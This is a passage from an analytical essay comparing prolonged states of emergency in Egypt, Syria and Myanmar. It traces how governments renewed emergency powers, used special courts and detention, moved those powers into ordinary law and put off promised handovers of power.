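During his 2005 election campaign, Mubarak promised to replace emergency rule with counter-terrorism legislation, but he did not promise to hand over power. The Assembly renewed the emergency in April 2006. According to the International Commission of Jurists, Prime Minister Ahmed Nazif announced in December 2006 that a referendum on the change would be held the following summer.

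The referendum came early, in March 2007, and voters approved amendments that let the authorities set aside constitutional guarantees against arbitrary arrest, search and surveillance in cases they designated as terrorism. The state gained the permanent powers that the new legislation was supposed to rest on, but did not lift the emergency in exchange. In December 2007 the drafting committee told Human Rights Watch that its bill was nearly complete. Six months later Nazif told parliament that there had not been time to prepare it. In 2010 he again pledged to lift the emergency once a "balanced law" was in place, but the government had still not published a draft.

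This end condition suited the government very well. It could prolong the emergency by leaving its own bill unfinished, without having to show every two years that terrorists still threatened the life of the nation, and no court or foreign body could finish the bill for it. Drafting a law that meets human rights standards is hard, so some delay did not prove bad faith, but after five years the difficulty of drafting was a weak excuse. Later events weaken it further, because Egypt adopted a broad anti-terrorism law in 2015 and another president still declared a nationwide emergency in 2017.

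Mubarak's critics had reason to fear that he would keep his promise to replace the emergency with a new law. Human Rights Watch wanted the emergency to end, but it also wanted the 2007 constitutional amendments repealed, because a law based on them could have made the same powers permanent.

### Terrorism as a justification

On 20 May 2008, six days before that year's vote, the state's own National Council for Human Rights said that "nothing any longer justifies the extension" of the emergency and that Egypt was enjoying a period of stability. Nazif replied in parliament that ordinary laws were not enough to resist terrorism.

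The strongest evidence for keeping the state of emergency comes from the 1990s. Two armed groups, al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya and Egyptian Islamic Jihad, fought the state in a campaign that killed more than a thousand people, including police officers, officials, Christians and tourists. In 1995 gunmen tried to kill Mubarak in Addis Ababa. In November 1997 attackers murdered 62 people at a temple near Luxor. It is hard to argue that Egypt faced no public emergency in those years, even if one doubts that every part of Law 162 was necessary to meet it.

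After Luxor the campaign largely stopped. The Egyptian Organization for Human Rights (EOHR) objected to the 2003 renewal, arguing that the country had seen no terrorist activity since 1997. The argument was sound at the time, but between 2004 and 2006 bombers attacked three resorts in the Sinai and killed more than a hundred people. The Assembly voted for the 2006 renewal days after the last of these attacks, at Dahab. When the National Council for Human Rights spoke of stability in 2008, the lull had lasted two years. The government could say that this was too short, but it never said how many quiet years would be enough.

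The claim that ordinary law was insufficient is weaker than the claim that the threat was real. Egypt had added terrorism offences with heavy penalties to its penal code in 1992. Beyond this, Law 162 mainly gave the government the power to detain people without proving any offence, and the Interior Ministry used that power well beyond terrorism cases. Human Rights Watch describes the case of Hany Nazeer, a blogger who had linked to a book that some people in his village found insulting to Islam. The ministry held him for nineteen months under six successive orders, while courts ordered his release five times. The government said it was protecting his life. Mus'ad Abul Fagr, a novelist who had criticised the treatment of the Sinai Bedouin, was on his thirteenth detention order.

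For this reason, the concession of 2010 could achieve little, although it wrote the limit to terrorism and drug cases into the renewal itself. The ministry did not have to show a judge any evidence that a detainee belonged to either category, and it often ignored judges' release orders. Lawyers and human rights groups estimated that about 5,000 people were in long-term detention without charge in 2008, and at least as many in 2010.

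The detentions may still have helped against terrorism. The insurgency of the 1990s ended while the emergency was in force, but the emergency lasted thirty-one years, and the government had the same powers while the insurgency was growing. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the detentions helped end it.

### Whether the emergency postponed a handover

Egypt elected parliaments under Mubarak, whereas Taiwan's authorities extended legislators' expired terms. Mubarak also renewed his own mandate every six years, and he hardly needed an emergency to do it. Under the constitution, the Assembly nominated a single candidate for president, whom voters could only accept or reject in a plebiscite, and the same man could be re-elected without limit. Since the ruling party controlled the Assembly, these rules already protected him from any rival. In 2005 he allowed other candidates to run for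 the first time, under rules that favoured his party.

The emergency protected Mubarak's rule, but it did not directly postpone a promised handover, because he had promised none. Whether it indirectly postponed a handover, by suppressing the people who might have forced one, depends on what Law 162 added to the regime's other tools.

In some areas the state of emergency added very little to the government's power. When the government gave up its emergency powers over censorship in 2010, Egyptian lawyers told Human Rights Watch that the concession was meaningless, because the authorities already used the press law and the penal code to censor publications. The emergency also cannot explain why the Muslim Brotherhood won 88 seats in the 2005 parliamentary elections and almost none in 2010, since it was in force for both. Between those elections, the government reduced the role of judges in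 supervising the polls.

The emergency mattered more when a court or prosecutor refused to cooperate. In April 2008 the security forces stopped a strike by textile workers at Mahalla, in the Nile delta, and detained scores of people. When the public prosecutor ordered twenty of them released, the Interior Ministry used the emergency law to rearrest them. In early 2007 a civilian court had dismissed all charges against Khairat al-Shatir, the Brotherhood's deputy leader, and fifteen colleagues. Within days Mubarak sent their cases to a military tribunal, which convicted al-Shatir and 24 other civilians in 2008. The president could refer civilians to military courts for ordinary crimes only during a state of emergency, so the link to the emergency is fairly clear in this case. FIDH counts five earlier referrals of Brotherhood members between 1995 and 2000, in which 79 people were imprisoned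 and 39 acquitted.

In 2012 the Brotherhood chose al-Shatir as its candidate in Egypt's first open presidential election, but the election commission barred him because of his conviction. The regime had used an emergency power to convict him after trying the civilian courts and failing. The commission also barred Ayman Nour, who had come second to Mubarak in 2005 and whom an ordinary criminal court had then jailed for forgery. His case shows that the regime could also remove a rival through the penal code, without emergency powers.

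### The military council's two promises

Mubarak resigned on 11 February 2011, and the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces took power. On 12 February it promised to lift the state of emergency for the coming parliamentary elections (Amnesty International, 2011). On 13 February it suspended the constitution, dissolved parliament and said it would run the country for six months, or until Egyptians had elected a parliament and a president.

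The second half of that formula made the six months useless as a deadline, since the council decided when to hold the elections. August 2011 passed without a vote. The government announced that month that it was taking steps to lift the emergency, but gave no date. Parliamentary elections began in November, with the emergency still in force. That month the security forces killed about fifty people during protests near the Interior Ministry, and the council's head, Field Marshal Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, promised a presidential election by the end of June 2012. The council kept this promise, which had a date, and Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood became president on 30 June 2012, more than sixteen months after the council took over.

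The emergency probably did not cause the extra ten months. The council ruled under its own proclamation, which gave it control of the election timetable, and Law 162 gave it no further power to delay a vote. But the law did help the council punish people who objected. A decree of April 2011 made it a crime to join strikes or demonstrations that obstructed public works, but only "during the state of emergency", which gave the council another reason to prolong the emergency. In September, a day after protesters broke into the Israeli embassy, the council widened the use of the emergency law. An Amnesty official quoted in Common Dreams' *30 Years of Emergency Law in Egypt, and Counting* (2011) called this the most serious erosion of human rights since Mubarak's fall.

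In January 2012 Tantawi limited the law to cases of "thuggery", much as Mubarak had limited it to terrorism and drugs. According to Human Rights Watch (2012), at least 188 people were in emergency detention that May. Police had arrested two of the men for drinking beer, which is not a crime in Egypt, and prosecutors had ordered both released.

In March 2011, voters approved an amendment that limited an emergency to six months unless a referendum extended it. But the existing emergency continued for another fourteen months without a referendum, until the term that Mubarak's parliament had granted in 2010 expired.

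### The expiry of 31 May 2012 and the weeks after it

The new parliament let the emergency lapse. Two days earlier Morsi, still a candidate, had said that existing laws were sufficient and that there was "no going back". The emergency courts stayed open, because Article 19 of Law 162 allowed them to finish pending cases, and the council had appointed judges to the state security system until March 2013. Military courts also continued to try civilians. Amnesty International's *Egypt must return to rule of law as state of emergency ends* (2012) reported that about a hundred people faced military prosecution after one protest in Cairo.

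On 13 June, less than a fortnight after the emergency ended, the justice ministry gave military police and intelligence officers the power to arrest civilians. An administrative court suspended the measure later that month, but the council had other means of keeping control. The Supreme Constitutional Court ordered the dissolution of the lower house on 14 June, and three days later the council claimed legislative power for itself. Morsi therefore took office without a parliament. The handover promised in 2011 did happen, but the council had reduced the powers it handed over, even though the emergency had already ended.

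Morsi recovered those powers in August. In January 2013, after deadly riots, he reimposed a state of emergency for thirty days in three cities on the Suez Canal. The army removed him that July. Also in 2013, the Constitutional Court struck down the paragraph of Law 162 that let the president order arrests and searches outside criminal procedure, according to JURIST's *Emergency Declared* (2017). The rest of the law remained in force, including its provisions on courts.

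### Lapse and redeclaration, 2017 to 2021

The 2014 constitution dropped the referendum requirement but shortened the time limit. An emergency could last three months with parliament's approval, and parliament could renew it once by a supermajority, for a maximum of six months.

President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had removed Morsi, declared a nationwide emergency on 10 April 2017. Bombers had just attacked two Coptic churches, so the danger was real and recent (Oxford Human Rights Hub, *Revolution and Counter-revolution in Egypt’s Emergency State*). Parliament approved the emergency and renewed it in July. The government let it lapse on 10 October, as the constitution required, then declared a new one to begin on 13 October (Brown and El-Sadany, 2017, *How a State of Emergency Became Egypt’s New Normal*).

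Legally, the new emergency was a first declaration, so it could last three months and then be renewed. The government repeated the manoeuvre in April and October 2018. Legal Agenda counted four declarations in eighteen months, with gaps of two or three days between emergencies. These declarations did not breach the six-month limit, because the constitution set no minimum interval between one emergency and the next. Even the abandoned referendum rule would not have prevented this, since the government never asked for a second extension.

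Brown and El-Sadany call this a clear breach of the constitution's spirit and arguably of its letter. They point out that just before the state of emergency lapsed in October 2017, the government had assigned a long list of offences to the emergency courts, which made little sense unless it already planned another emergency.

Legal Agenda further argues that if each emergency was really new, every decree issued under the previous one had lapsed with it. The government would then have had to reappoint the emergency judges, and prosecutors would have had to send any case not yet in court to the ordinary judges. But the government did not reappoint the judges, and the courts kept sitting through the gaps between emergencies. If the emergency was instead continuous, it had lasted far longer than six months. The government treated its emergencies as separate under the constitution but as continuous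 when it came to the courts. Legal Agenda concludes that most of the resulting judgments are void. This is one side's legal opinion, but the inconsistency behind it is hard to explain away.

Parliament could have stopped this by refusing its approval, but the International Commission of Jurists (2018) found that it had failed to act as a check. The emergency courts had a wide remit. The prime minister referred ten types of offence to them, and Legal Agenda found that only three had any connection with terrorism. Most of the others concerned demonstrations, strikes and blocked roads.

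Sisi ended the emergency on 25 October 2021. As Nader reported at the time, Egypt had been under a state of emergency since 1967, apart from fairly brief breaks before Sadat's death and after the 2011 uprising.

### Emergency powers in ordinary law

By 2021 the government could do without a declared emergency. It had a protest law, the anti-terrorism law of 2015, a separate law on terrorist entities and a cybercrime law. A 2014 decree had put public facilities under army protection and sent civilians accused of offences there to military courts. Parliament made that arrangement permanent within weeks of the end of the emergency. France had also moved emergency powers into ordinary law in 2017, but Egypt did so on a larger scale and with weaker courts.

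For *Egypt After the State of Emergency*, Hamdy interviewed lawyers and former defendants some fifteen years after the uprising. They describe a system that relies on pretrial detention. Prosecutors charge critics with joining a terrorist group or spreading false news, then keep them in custody while the investigation continues. Ziad El-Elaimy, a lawyer and former member of parliament, says that thousands of people have spent five or six years under investigation without a final trial. In his view, the state evaded the law under Mubarak and has since written its unlawful practices into law.

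Mubarak's police had little need for long pretrial detention, because they could hold people under Law 162 without starting a criminal case. Some of those detainees spent more than a decade in prison while the ministry disregarded court orders. Several of the people Hamdy interviewed remember the Mubarak years as milder, with pretrial detention that lasted weeks or months and could be challenged in court, but reports from that time do not support this as a general description. The form of detention has changed, but the interviews cannot show whether more people are detained now, or for longer.

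In 2025 Egypt adopted a new code of criminal procedure, which Hamdy presents as the latest step in the same direction. No nationwide emergency has replaced the one that Sisi lifted. The anti-terrorism law that Mubarak named as the condition for ending emergency rule is now one of the main laws used to prosecute political opponents. It has no expiry date, so the government does not need to ask parliament to renew it, as it did with the emergency.

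## Syria, 1963 to 2011: an emergency with no end date

A group of officers declared Syria's state of emergency on 8 March 1963 under a law that set no time limit. Nobody ever had to vote on extending it, whereas Egypt's parliament voted every two or three years on whether to prolong Mubarak's emergency. Syria's stayed in force for forty-eight years, until Bashar al-Assad ended it on 21 April 2011, five weeks into an uprising.

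### The decree of 1962 and the order of 1963

During its union with Egypt, Syria had the same emergency law, Law 162 of 1958. Syria left the union in 1961, and in December 1962 its government issued its own emergency law, Legislative Decree 51. The grounds for declaring an emergency and the powers available under one were much the same as in the 1958 law, but the prime minister held those powers as martial law governor, with the interior minister as his deputy. Both could send people who disobeyed their orders to military courts.

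Egyptian and Syrian law differed on how an emergency ended. From 1972, an Egyptian declaration had to state how long the emergency would last. Under Article 10 of the Syrian decree, only another legislative decree could end an emergency (Macaulay, *Syria*, 2005). The government did not have to renew it, or to lift it once the danger had passed.

The decree set two conditions for declaring an emergency. A cabinet meeting chaired by the president had to adopt the declaration by a two-thirds majority, and parliament had to receive it at its next sitting. It seems that neither happened in 1963. Officers of the Baath party, an Arab nationalist and socialist movement, overthrew the government with several allies, and their National Council for the Revolutionary Command declared the emergency the same day by Military Order No. 2. The order came from a military council rather than the cabinet, and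 Syrians did not elect another parliament until 1973. In 2001 the UN Human Rights Committee asked a Syrian delegation how the country declared an emergency. In the committee's *Summary record of the 1916th meeting* (2001), the delegate, a law dean named Sarraj, recites both conditions but does not claim that anyone met them in 1963.

Legal Agenda also considers the emergency void because parliament took no part in adopting Decree 51. This argument is weaker, since the rule it cites covers declarations of emergency, not how the emergency law itself is made. As with Taiwan's martial law, the missing approvals probably changed little in practice, because the officers controlled the army and could have appointed a cabinet to vote as they wished.

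Accounts of the declaration often misidentify the decree that made it or the leader responsible. The Syrian Arab Republic's *Second periodic report of States parties due in 1984* (2000) describes Legislative Decree 1 of 9 March 1963 as an amendment to the emergency law, but Macaulay attributes the declaration to that decree. Hafez al-Assad, Bashar's father, was one of the officers who planned the coup, but he did not take power until November 1970, more than seven years after the emergency began. Some press articles nevertheless attribute the emergency to him.

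### What the 1973 constitution left in place

Assad neither ended the emergency nor gave it a proper legal basis when he gave Syria a permanent constitution in 1973. Under Article 101 of the text, which Refworld publishes in English, the president could declare and terminate an emergency "in the manner stated in the law", which meant under the 1962 decree. Article 153 kept older legislation in force until it was amended to fit the constitution, and set no deadline. The emergency law could therefore continue indefinitely to let officials open letters and detain people on suspicion, even though the constitution guaranteed private correspondence and banned unlawful detention.

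It was also very difficult to bring the conflict before a judge. The Supreme Constitutional Court could review a law only before the president promulgated it, and a legislative decree only if a quarter of the People's Assembly objected within fifteen days of the relevant session. Neither procedure allowed it to review a decree from 1962. The president also appointed all five of the court's judges.

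Syrians voted for the Assembly every four years and for the president every seven, and the emergency did not postpone any of these elections. But Article 8 of the constitution made the Baath the "leading party" in society and the state. Under Article 84, the party's leadership proposed a single presidential candidate, the Assembly nominated him, and voters could accept or reject him. Egypt had a similar arrangement under Mubarak until 2005. Syria's constitution kept rivals out, and would have done so without an emergency.

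### The Supreme State Security Court

The emergency law at first sent political cases to military courts. In March 1968 the government created the Supreme State Security Court by Legislative Decree 47 to take over their work, although some military courts kept operating. The new court published nothing and excluded the public. Human Rights Watch's *Far From Justice* (2009) therefore relies on accounts from defence lawyers, former defendants, Syrian rights groups and foreign diplomats, whose presence the court began to tolerate in 2004.

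The court could try anyone, civilian or soldier, in any case the martial law governor sent it. Decree 47 preserved the right of defence but exempted the court from the ordinary rules of procedure. Its three judges, one of them a military officer, were usually Baath members, and for years they sat in a converted flat in Damascus. Defendants could not appeal. Sentences required the president's approval, but in practice the interior minister gave it, and he also signed the orders referring defendants to the court. In its reply to the UN, the Syrian Arab Republic (2002) nevertheless called presidential review "a major safeguard" that went beyond a right of appeal.

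Little is known about the court's first two decades. In July 1979 it tried members of a communist group in three days and sentenced five of them to death. The authorities executed the five three days later. In the 1980s the government mostly held its opponents without trial, and it is unclear whether the court sat at all. It resumed work in 1992, and some of the defendants had by then been in detention since 1980. That August it put about 600 political detainees on trial together. It tried thousands of people in the years that followed.

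Human Rights Watch identified 237 cases that the court decided between January 2007 and June 2008. The court convicted at least 153 of the defendants under vague provisions on speech, such as "weakening national sentiment", and described at least 106 as Salafis, followers of a strict form of Islam. At least 33 said that security officers had tortured them into confessing, and Human Rights Watch found no sign that the court investigated any of these claims. Trials usually had four sessions, often under half an hour each, spaced so far apart that half the defendants waited three years or more between arrest and sentence. The court sentenced one 67-year-old man to three years in prison because a security agent had overheard him insulting the president in a café.

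A few of the defendants had explosives or specific plans for attacks, but in most of the Islamist cases prosecutors offered little evidence beyond CDs and books by radical clerics. Human Rights Watch later reported that the court stopped sitting in July 2008, after a riot at the prison that held most of its defendants, and resumed in March 2009.

### War with Israel and armed groups

Syria's government never named a single threat whose end would also end the emergency. Sarraj told the UN Committee that the emergency had persisted "for a succession of reasons": violent opposition to the new regime in 1963, Israel's seizure of Syrian territory in 1967, a campaign of assassinations by the Muslim Brotherhood from 1975, and fighting with Israel in Lebanon in 1982. He also cited a rumour that Israel was about to attack again.

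Several of these dangers were serious. Syria lost the Golan Heights to Israel in 1967 and fought another war in 1973 to try to recover them. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Islamist militants killed officials and soldiers in a campaign that threatened Assad's hold on power. A government facing these threats could reasonably claim a public emergency, but that does not excuse what Assad did with it. His forces killed thousands of people when they crushed a revolt in the city of Hama in 1982.

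The emergency is harder to justify in its later years. Macaulay describes the country as relatively calm from the late 1980s, even when Hafez al-Assad died in 2000 and his son succeeded him. Attacks resumed in 2004 on a much smaller scale. A car bomb that killed 17 people in Damascus in September 2008 was one of the deadliest attacks in a dozen years. The government's use of the security court did not follow the level of danger. The court was busiest after 1992, when the insurgency was over, partly because the government was finally trying people it had arrested during the insurgency. The government had also released some 3,500 long-term detainees in late 1991.

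The Israeli occupation gave the government a better argument, because it was ongoing. In its 2002 reply the government asked how the Committee could call for an end to the emergency in such circumstances. Israel was the stronger military power, and in April 2001 it had bombed a Syrian radar station in Lebanon. But the Golan front had been mostly quiet since 1974, and it is hard to see how jailing bloggers and Kurdish activists helped to defend it. Macaulay points out that Israel had itself been under a continuous state of emergency since 1948. It held competitive elections throughout, so the state of war between the two countries did not in itself require one-party rule.

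The government also undermined its own case. In its 2000 report, it described the emergency law as necessary against imminent threats and, a few paragraphs later, as "virtually in abeyance". Sarraj said that officials now used the law only for serious crimes such as murder and drug trafficking, and held nobody under it for more than seven days. Ordinary police powers should be enough for such cases. When the Committee asked why Syria had never notified the UN of any derogation from the Covenant, he said there had been none. If so, the government did not need Article 4, the emergency clause its written reports relied on.

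Some official claims about how little the government used these laws were probably false. In its 2002 reply, the government said that nobody had applied a 1965 decree against opposing the aims of the revolution since the year it was adopted. But according to Human Rights Watch, the security court convicted eight Kurds of "opposing the goals of the revolution" in 1993, after they distributed a leaflet. The UN Human Rights Committee noted the government's assurance that the emergency was rarely put into effect, and recommended that Syria formally lift it as soon as possible.

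### Promises of reform without a date

Syria's rulers never promised to hand over power by a set date. The officers who seized power in 1963 called their coup a revolution and did not promise to restore the government they had overthrown. In Schmitt's terms, they were sovereign dictators from the start, although they governed under an emergency law written to protect the existing order.

Syria's rulers promised from time to time to use the emergency less. In June 1978 the Damascus bar association resolved that lawyers who pleaded before the special courts would be in breach of discipline. The following year, the Baath's coalition partners asked for limits on the security court. Hafez al-Assad told a party congress in early 1980 that ordinary courts should prevail over special ones "as soon as possible", but detention without trial became more common soon afterwards.

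Hopes rose again when Bashar al-Assad took office in July 2000. The human rights activist Manna wrote some months later that the authorities had released almost 600 prisoners and were making far fewer arrests, but that it was hard to speak of notable change. In August 2001 the security services arrested ten opposition leaders. In its 2002 reply to the UN, the government mentioned a planned law on political parties but gave no date for it. In June 2005 a Baath congress recommended using the emergency law in fewer situations, again without giving a date.

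Almost six years later, that recommendation had led to very little. On 23 February 2011, with uprisings under way in neighbouring countries, Abdul Karim al-Sayed, an independent member of parliament, proposed that a committee review the emergency law. The justice minister replied that the state of war with Israel made the law essential. The speaker put the proposal to a vote, and none of the other 249 members supported it, according to The National's *Syrian MP calls for review of harsh emergency laws*.

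### The decrees of 21 April 2011

Mass protests began in Syria in mid-March. Assad appointed a committee of lawyers to study the emergency law, and within a month he had decided to end it. JURIST's *Syria ends 48-year emergency rule* (2011) reports that the legislature had approved the bill that week, but in fact the cabinet approved it. Assad then signed four decrees on the same day.

| Decree | What it did | What the authorities could still do |
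|---|---|---|
| 161 | Ended the state of emergency | Take "immediate measures" in a grave danger, under Article 113 of the constitution |
| 53 | Abolished the Supreme State Security Court and sent its pending cases to ordinary courts | Prosecute the same offences under the penal code |
| 54 | Recognised a right to demonstrate | Refuse permits and treat unlicensed gatherings as riots |
| 55 | Made the police, or agencies acting for them, responsible for investigating crimes and questioning suspects | Hold a suspect for up to sixty days |

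*Decrees on Ending State of Emergency, Abolishing SSSC* (2011), a report by the state news agency SANA, gives the text of Decree 54. The decree required the organisers of a demonstration to apply to the interior ministry at least five days ahead, list their slogans, and sign a notarised pledge to pay for any damage. The ministry had a week to reply, after which silence counted as consent. If organisers applied less than a week ahead, an official could therefore leave the application unanswered until after the planned date without breaking the rules.

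SANA's summary of Decree 55 omits the sixty-day detention period. Legal Agenda explains that the decree let the police delegate their powers to the security agencies, which could then hold a detainee incommunicado for the full sixty days. Sarraj had told the UN in 2001 that the ordinary code required a judge to question an arrested person within 24 hours, and that emergency detention never exceeded seven days. By those figures, the reform allowed much longer detention under ordinary law than the government had admitted to under the emergency.

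Counter-terrorism Law No. 19 of 2012 defined terrorism as acts intended to create panic or damage the state, committed with weapons or "by any other means of any type". It increased the penalty for forming a terrorist organisation if the aim was to change the system of government, and it punished people who ran websites that promoted terrorism. In July Assad set up a Counter-terrorism Court, which Legal Agenda regards as the security court's successor. The government was by then fighting a civil war against armed groups, some of them jihadist, and had some reason for a law against terrorism, but prosecutors also used this one against peaceful demonstrators and medical workers. As in Egypt, the government had moved emergency powers into ordinary law, so it could use them without declaring an emergency.

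### Whether the emergency law was a cause or a symptom

Four days after Assad lifted the emergency, the army laid siege to Daraa, the southern city where the protests had started. He ruled for another thirteen years without an emergency law, during a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The worst repression in modern Syrian history took place after the emergency had ended. This supports the objection, which applies to every case here, that an emergency law is a symptom of a dictator's power rather than a cause of it, because a dictator who controls the army and the courts does not need one.

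Evidence from before 2011 also supports this. Of the ten opposition leaders arrested in 2001, the security court sentenced eight to between two and ten years. An ordinary criminal court sentenced the other two, both members of parliament, to five years each. Later in the decade, the authorities seem to have preferred to try well-known activists in the ordinary courts. One of the security court's most common charges in 2007 and 2008 was weakening national sentiment in wartime or when Syria "is expecting a war". This offence came from the ordinary penal code, so abolishing the court did not remove it.

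Amnesty International argued in 2001 that emergency legislation had created "a parallel regime", which in effect cancelled the safeguards in Syria's constitution and ordinary laws. Such legislation can be useful even to a ruler who could survive without it, because it organises the work of repression. Decree 51 and Decree 47 established for thousands of officials who could arrest whom, where the case went and who approved the sentence. Assad's government evidently valued such an arrangement, since it set up a new special court fifteen months after closing the old one.

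Emergency law also protected the officials who carried out the arrests. Neither the military courts nor the security court had jurisdiction over the conduct of the security forces, so judges could refuse to hear evidence of torture. Part of this protection came from a separate 1969 decree that did not depend on the emergency. It barred prosecutions of intelligence officers without their agency's consent.

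The law's effect on people who were never arrested is harder to measure. Macaulay reports that security offices kept stocks of signed arrest orders with the name and date left blank. Some officers reportedly took bribes from people who wanted a neighbour arrested and filled in the orders for them. When any office can do this, people have good reason to avoid politics, and the government may need to make fewer arrests. Informers and a harsh penal code would have caused plenty of fear without an emergency, so it is impossible to say how much the emergency law added.

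The lifting of the emergency in 2011 is also a poor test of how Assad would have governed without such powers, because he issued Decree 55 the same day. Emergency law most plausibly made repression in Syria easier to administer but did little to decide who ruled. It mattered more in Egypt, where the government needed a way around judges and prosecutors, than in Syria, where the courts obstructed the Assads much less. Still, the main opposition coalition, founded in late 2012, thought the 1963 order was worth revoking a second time and issued its own decree to cancel it, as The Syrian Observer's *Coalition Revokes State Of Emergency in Syria* records.

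### The transition since December 2024

Rebel forces took Damascus on 8 December 2024, and Assad fled to Russia. Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led the strongest armed group, said that month that elections might take up to four years. Other commanders named him president in January 2025. On 13 March he signed a constitutional declaration that set a five-year transition, to end with a permanent constitution and elections held under it. Syria's rulers had now promised to hand over power in March 2030. The declaration has no provision for what happens if the constitution isn't ready by then.

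Article 41 of the constitutional declaration limits emergency rule much more strictly than the 1962 decree did. The president may declare an emergency for up to three months, with the approval of the National Security Council and after consulting the speaker of parliament and the head of the constitutional court. He may extend it for a second term only with the People's Assembly's approval. The constitutional declaration also bans exceptional courts and promises to undo the unjust verdicts of Assad's terrorism court.

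These limits depend on people whom Sharaa largely chooses. He chairs the National Security Council and appoints the judges of the constitutional court and a third of the Assembly. Local electoral bodies select the other members, supervised by a committee he named. That selection began in October 2025, without a popular vote. The Assembly may still be independent, but Mubarak's parliament also had the right to refuse an extension and never used it.

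Syria has real reasons for a long transition. When the war ended, millions of Syrians were living abroad or away from their homes, and the country had no reliable voter register. In the week before Sharaa signed the declaration, supporters of Assad attacked the security forces on the coast, and more than a thousand people died in the fighting and in reprisals. Many of the dead were Alawite civilians killed by pro-government fighters. The declaration lets Sharaa stay in office until 2030 without declaring an emergency. As with Egypt's military council in 2011, the rules of the transition determine when the handover takes place.

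## Myanmar, 2021 to 2026: a dated election promise moved by repeated extensions

Myanmar's army gave a date for its promised elections, whereas Mubarak promised no handover and the Assads promised reform without saying when. The army overthrew an elected government on 1 February 2021, declared a state of emergency and promised new elections. Six months later its commander, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, said they would take place by August 2023. Voting did not begin until 28 December 2025. By then the authorities had extended the emergency seven times, although the constitution "normally" allows two extensions.

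### The emergency articles of the 2008 constitution

The army, which had ruled Myanmar for most of the half-century before 2011, wrote these rules into its 2008 constitution. The constitution also reserves a quarter of the seats in parliament for serving officers. They can block any amendment to the emergency articles, because it needs the votes of more than three quarters of all members and then a referendum.

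Article 417 of Myanmar's constitution, which the legal organisation ICNL publishes in English, lets the president declare a nationwide emergency for one year after coordinating with the National Defence and Security Council. Six of the council's eleven members are officers or army nominees. The article applies when someone tries to take over the country's sovereignty by "insurgency, violence and wrongful forcible means" and the attempt threatens to break up the country or its "national solidarity", or to cause the loss of its sovereignty.

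Under Article 418, the president transfers all legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander-in-chief so that he can "speedily restore" the original situation, wording that echoes Schmitt's account of the commissarial dictator. According to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, parliament stops work and all office-holders except the president and vice-presidents lose their posts, at every level of government.

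If the commander has not finished within the year, he explains why and asks for more time. Under Article 421, the president may "normally permit two extensions" of six months each, and must report them to parliament. Article 425 repeats the wording for cases where parliament's term has run out, but the council then grants the extensions and has no parliament to report to.

The emergency ends when the commander himself reports that he has accomplished his duties. If parliament's term has expired by then, the council must hold a general election within six months. The council could refuse to extend the commander's powers, but the army has a majority on it.

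### The declaration of 1 February 2021

In November 2020 the National League for Democracy (NLD), the party of Aung San Suu Kyi, won 79.5 per cent of the elected seats in parliament. The army and its allied party, the Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP), complained of fraud in the voter lists, and the army said about 10.5 million ballots might be fraudulent. The election commission, whose decisions on such disputes are final, rejected the complaints on 28 January. According to ICNL's *Rule by Decree by Myanmar Tatmadaw* (2021), reputable independent observers saw some errors but no evidence of fraud.

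Soldiers detained Suu Kyi, the president and other NLD leaders on the morning the new parliament was due to meet. The army declared Myint Swe, a vice-president it had nominated, acting president, and he signed the emergency order. In a statement that The National printed in full, the army alleged "terrible fraud" and treated the refusal to address it as a wrongful attempt to take over the country's sovereignty. It also mentioned protests and the display of provocative flags, but no armed attack. The statement gave the commander full powers "to perform scrutiny of the voter lists and to take action".

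In *Unconstitutionality of the 2021 Military Coup in Myanmar*, Noel finds fault with almost every step. Nothing in the constitution suggests that election fraud counts as "wrongful forcible means", and there was a commission to deal with fraud. Detaining a president does not make his office vacant, so Myint Swe had no authority to sign. Nobody informed parliament, and only the council's military side attended its meeting, because the army was holding some of the civilian members.

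Noel also suspects that the army chose the date deliberately. The old parliament's term had ended the day before, and the new one's had not begun. The timing also helped the army later by bringing extensions under Article 425, with no parliament to report to.

The rulers of Taiwan and Syria could probably have obtained the missing approvals if they had tried. Myanmar's army could not have, because the lawful president belonged to the party it was removing, so following the valid procedure would have prevented the emergency.

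### The promise and its first postponement

On the day of the coup, the army promised to rerun the elections after the one-year emergency and then hand power to "an elected party which meets the democratic standards", according to People's Daily Online's *Myanmar military to hold new elections after 1-year state of emergency* (2021). The constitution allows six months for organising a vote, so Myanmar should have had an election by the end of July 2022.

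In late July 2021 a new election commission appointed by the army annulled the 2020 results. The commander had by then scrutinised the voter lists and taken action, as the emergency declaration required. He could therefore have reported his duties accomplished halfway through the first year of the emergency.

On 1 August he instead explained on television how long he could stay in power. The constitution, he said, "permits only two extensions" of six months. He counted on both and added six months to prepare the vote, which took him to August 2023 (Astro Awani's *Myanmar to hold general elections in second half of 2023*, 2021). This moved the election back by a year, before the council had granted any extension. He also took the title of prime minister and pledged to hold the election "without fail" (Michigan Public's *Myanmar's Military Leader Declares Himself Prime Minister And Promises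 Elections*, 2021).

### Seven extensions

The last column of the table adds the constitution's six months to each new expiry date.

| Council's decision | Reason given | Effect on the promised election | Legal deadline for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2022 | Preparations for the election | None, since the August 2023 plan assumed this extension | End of January 2023 |
| 31 July 2022 | Preparations for the election | None, since the plan assumed this one too | End of July 2023 |
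| 31 January 2023 | An "extraordinary situation", violence by opponents, unfinished voter rolls | Put August 2023 in doubt | End of January 2024 |
| 31 July 2023 | Continuing unrest | August 2023 passed without a vote | End of July 2024 |
| 31 January 2024 | The situation was "not normal", and the army was fighting "terrorists" | Delayed again | End of January 2025 |
| 31 July 2024 | Accurate ballots and a census | Moved to 2025 | End of July 2025 |
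| 31 January 2025 | "Stability and peace" still needed | Second half of 2025 at the earliest | End of January 2026 |

The council cited only election preparations as its reason for the two extensions of 2022, according to China Daily's reports on the first, *Myanmar extends state of emergency for 6 more months* (2022), and the second, *Myanmar extends state of emergency for another 6 months* (2022). The second report also gives two years as the constitutional maximum.

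The justification changed when that maximum ran out. At the council's meeting in January 2023, Min Aung Hlaing still complained of fraud in 2020, but he also reported deaths and injuries that he blamed on his opponents' violence (Eleven Media's *NDSC decides to extend country’s State of Emergency by further six months*, 2023). He reportedly set two conditions: completing the review of the voter rolls, and being able to vote in at least half of all electoral districts (ConstitutionNet, 2023). The council added that security was not stable. The army also extended martial law in 37 townships (International IDEA's *Junta extends state of emergency and martial law*, 2023).

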